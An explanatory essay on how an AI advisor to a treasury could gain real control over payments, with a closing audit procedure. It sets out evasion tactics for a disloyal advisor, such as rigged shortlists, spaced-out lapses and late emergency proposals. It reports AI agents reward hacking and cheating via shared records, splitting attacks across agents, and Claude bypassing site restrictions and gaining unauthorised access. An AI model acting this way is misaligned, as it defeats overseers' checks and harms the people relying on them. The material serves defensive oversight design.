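An advisor that cannot move money may look harmless. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. In their model, a principal and an advisor both investigate several projects. The principal finds out which is best with probability E, and the advisor does so with probability e. A principal who knows the answer picks its own favourite. One who doesn't know approves whatever the advisor proposes, because a blind choice might be worse. The advisor therefore controls the outcome with probability

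(1 − E) × e.

The more the principal trusts the advisor, the less it checks. Let B be the principal's payoff from its favourite project, and let α be the share of B that it expects from the advisor's favourite. A little more checking is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal, who stops when checking costs more than that. If the total cost of checking is BE² ÷ 2 (a convenient assumption), the principal does best with

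E = 1 − αe.

With invented figures for a new advisor and an established one, this gives:

| Advisor | α | e | Minister knows the answer independently | Advisor controls the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% | 32% |
| Established | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | 86% |

The minister has the same formal powers in both rows.

Approving proposals blindly makes sense in this model because the advisor's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. A transfer that brings down the government violates that assumption. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the projects would do harm, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the advisor produces evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. This works only if the principal can verify the evidence. A minister who cannot judge the investment case for moving the reserves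 can still ask the receiving bank directly who owns the account.

An advisor can also control a decision without recommending anything. Suppose ten banks could safely hold the reserves, and the advisor's accomplices control an eleventh. The advisor gives the minister a shortlist of three: the accomplices' bank and two others with obvious defects. The minister compares them carefully and chooses the accomplices' bank. If the minister asks for more facts, the advisor supplies those too. The UAE Cabinet's AI advisors, which assess each subject before ministers decide on it, can shape decisions in this way even if they are honest.

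Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often the principal overrules the advisor, allowing for proposals the advisor held back because it expected to lose. They also suggest looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom people in the organisation try to please. If bankers who want the treasury's business court the advisor and ignore the minister, the advisor probably has the real authority. The count of overrulings can mislead, because an advisor could recommend a plainly bad bank so that the minister rejects it and chooses the bank the advisor wanted.

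### Approval without checking

An approver who lets through 5% of bad proposals cuts the transfer's chance of success from 90% to 4.5%. One who lets through 90% leaves it at

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%,

and deterring the advisor would then take a stake of about 4.7 billion. A second approver who is just as careless brings the figure down only to 73%. For the existing stake of 50 million to be enough, a single approver must pass no more than about 4.8% of bad proposals. Two approvers who judge independently can each pass up to about 22%.

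A disloyal advisor can also choose when to act. If both approvers sign everything in the week before the budget, the transfer has a 90% chance of succeeding that week, however carefully they read for the rest of the year.

A record with almost no rejections is a sign of trouble, especially if approval takes two minutes whether the proposal is one page or sixty. But an honest and competent advisor would also have few proposals rejected, so the treasury cannot learn much from the record until it submits some bad proposals of its own as a test.

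The usual cause is too much work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an organisation does best to give a manager more subordinates than the manager can supervise well, because an overloaded manager interferes less and subordinates who expect to get their way work harder to find good projects. That is reasonable for ordinary business, but unwise for decisions that nobody can undo. Reading only the 12 yearly treasury payments above the 45 million cap, instead of all 2,000, gives an approver about four weeks for each instead of about an hour.

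### Permitted steps that add up

Suppose one official allows the advisor to add recipients to an approved list, which seems safe because the advisor still needs a signature to pay them. A year later, another official lets it pay anyone on the list without a signature, assuming that somebody has vetted the names. Each decision was reasonable given what that official knew, but together they let the advisor pay anyone without a signature.

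Separate caps can also add up. If three departments each allow the advisor 45 million a quarter, one for payments, one for bond purchases and one for loan guarantees, it controls 135 million a quarter, three times its expected penalty. The warning sign is that nobody in the treasury can list everything the advisor is able to do.

Attackers have used this weakness against AI systems. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that got past safeguards by dividing a campaign among several AI agents. Checking requests one at a time can miss the purpose that connects them. Anderson argues more broadly that a group of agents may be unsafe even when each one is safe by itself.

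### Emergencies

Urgency gives an advisor more real authority. In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can investigate only after the advisor makes a proposal, and every day of delay costs money. The sooner the opportunity expires, the less the principal investigates, and a principal who trusts the advisor enough approves at once. An advisor whose proposal would not survive a proper check might therefore gain by submitting it late. Aghion and Tirole suggest, but do not formally show, that a late proposal could be a reason for suspicion.

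The treasury's 14-day delay can hold the transfer's chance of success to 4.0%, but an emergency procedure that skips the delay raises it back to 90%. If nine of last year's twelve large transfers went through as emergencies, the delay protected only three of them. It is also a warning sign if the person who declares an emergency made the proposal that then escapes scrutiny, or if the advisor could have foreseen the deadline weeks earlier.

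### Trust and the cost of constant checking

After several good years, people may check an advisor less even though no rule has changed. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) found the same tendency in AI models. Four agents had to escape from a room by submitting a password made from the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent knew only its own puzzle and could pay a coin to check another. An agent that submitted a wrong password was eliminated, and if nobody submitted one in a round, an agent was eliminated at random. Three agents ran on the model under test and the fourth followed a script.

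When the scripted partner was always right, the four more capable models made about 60–85% fewer checks if they remembered earlier games than if they didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. This saved coins, but the models would have checked a traitor just as rarely if it had always been right until it betrayed them.

The models checked more after failures, but how they responded depended on timing. After a partner failed in two consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that partner's puzzle. When the two failures were four games apart, it aimed 24% there, the same as for a partner that had never failed. If human approvers react similarly, an advisor could avoid suspicion by spacing out its lapses. The treasury should therefore count lapses over the advisor's whole term.

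Never relaxing the checks also does harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash still made 5.7 checks a game with a perfect partner, and it scored worst in every version of the game. When the partner sometimes failed, its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Rounds in which nobody submitted a password caused 99% of its eliminations. Chen concludes that requiring maximum checking is not a safety policy.

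This conclusion depends partly on the rules of the game, which penalized hesitation heavily and never let one wrong answer ruin more than one game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, may also have been indecisive for other reasons, and Chen ran each scripted-history condition only five to ten times. A treasury, by contrast, normally loses very little by waiting two weeks to move its reserves. The result is a good argument for checking fewer small payments, where delay can easily cost more than the occasional error, but it gives little reason to check fewer large transfers.

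### Approvers who share a mistake

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them nearly $900 million (Dickinson Law, *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022). According to the district court's 2021 opinion, the bank's software could process the transaction only as if Revlon were repaying its loans in full. To keep the repayment inside the bank, staff had to fill in three fields on the screen, but they filled in only one. The three people who entered, checked and approved the payment all believed that one field was enough.

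Reviewers who have all learned the same wrong rule will miss every error that follows from it, no matter how many reviewers there are. Citibank's payment was an accident, but a disloyal advisor who knew of the approvers' mistaken belief could have caused it on purpose.

The treasury should suspect that its approvers share a fault if they learned the job from the same person or all work from the advisor's summary. AI reviewers pose a similar risk, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

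### When one breach becomes a precedent

A bad approval may also encourage further breaches. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could instead submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

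Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepted code passing the visible tests, but showed them no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents could also see a working method in the record. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

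The effect varied greatly between models. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In a smaller trial, Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times (*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, 2026). No run copied the cheat, but none removed it either. A treasury's AI agents could likewise never copy a breach, yet leave the original in its files for years.

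Some agents do report cheating by others. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grading, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, while about a quarter reported the cheating. Warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one honest agent's warning and 2 after a second. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a single warning.

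These results are a reason to be careful with shared records, though they involved coding shortcuts and do not show that agents would join a plot to empty a treasury. Approvers need to see rejected proposals so that an advisor cannot keep resubmitting them, but other AI agents probably should not see them. Handing the work to a new agent also helps. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that began with an empty record.

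### AI systems that get around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude taking actions on real websites that its operators had not intended. In some cases it worked around restrictions on data or limits in its own browsing tool. In others it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A restriction that a system can get around while trying to finish an ordinary task would not stop a system that meant harm.

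Sometimes a stated limit was never in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

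Anthropic's search for such cases was also incomplete at first. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests that it thought might have had internet access and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the initial scan flagged. This search found nothing else of similar severity.

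The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. Claude may also overlook the same problems when reviewing its own transcripts that it overlooked when producing them.

Anthropic has since added a check that acts before damage occurs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) detects that a model is trying to escape a test environment or is unexpectedly online, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Against a decisive betrayal, this is far more useful than reviewing transcripts afterwards.

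### A short audit

A treasury could check its limits in four steps, once a year and whenever the advisor gains new access. The people who carry out the steps should not depend on the advisor for information.

1. Test the approvers with planted bad proposals. Someone other than the advisor writes fraudulent proposals as convincing as a clever advisor's and mixes them with real ones, while the payment office keeps a secret list so that no money moves. If an approver passes a share m of bad proposals, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. A lone approver has to catch 62 in a row before the treasury can be 95% confident that m is below 4.8%. With two approvers, 13 each would be enough to show that both are below 22%, but only if they judge independently. To avoid relying on that assumption, the treasury can send both approvers the same 62 proposals and see whether any gets past both.

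2. Total up the advisor's cumulative authority. The auditors list everything that the advisor, its copies and anyone who signs for it unread could do in the three months a theft might take to discover, then compare the total with the 45 million cap. They should work from the actual settings of the payment system and try a few forbidden actions themselves, because the rulebook will not show a configuration error.

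3. Rehearse reversal. Citibank asked for its money back, but some lenders refused, and the district court let them keep about $500 million. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022. The bank settled with the last of the ten lenders that December, more than two years after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The treasury should send a small real payment abroad and time how long it takes to get the money back. If it could recover a payment only by suing, it should treat that payment as irreversible. It should also cut off the advisor's access for a day to find out whether the payment office can work without it.

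4. Review every exception. Somebody who did not grant the exception asks who requested it, who benefited, whether the emergency was real and whether the normal rule came back into force afterwards. Each exception should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it with a written reason. If the reviewer finds that one was unjustified, the treasury should also recheck later approvals that cited it, and remove it from any record that AI agents use as a guide.
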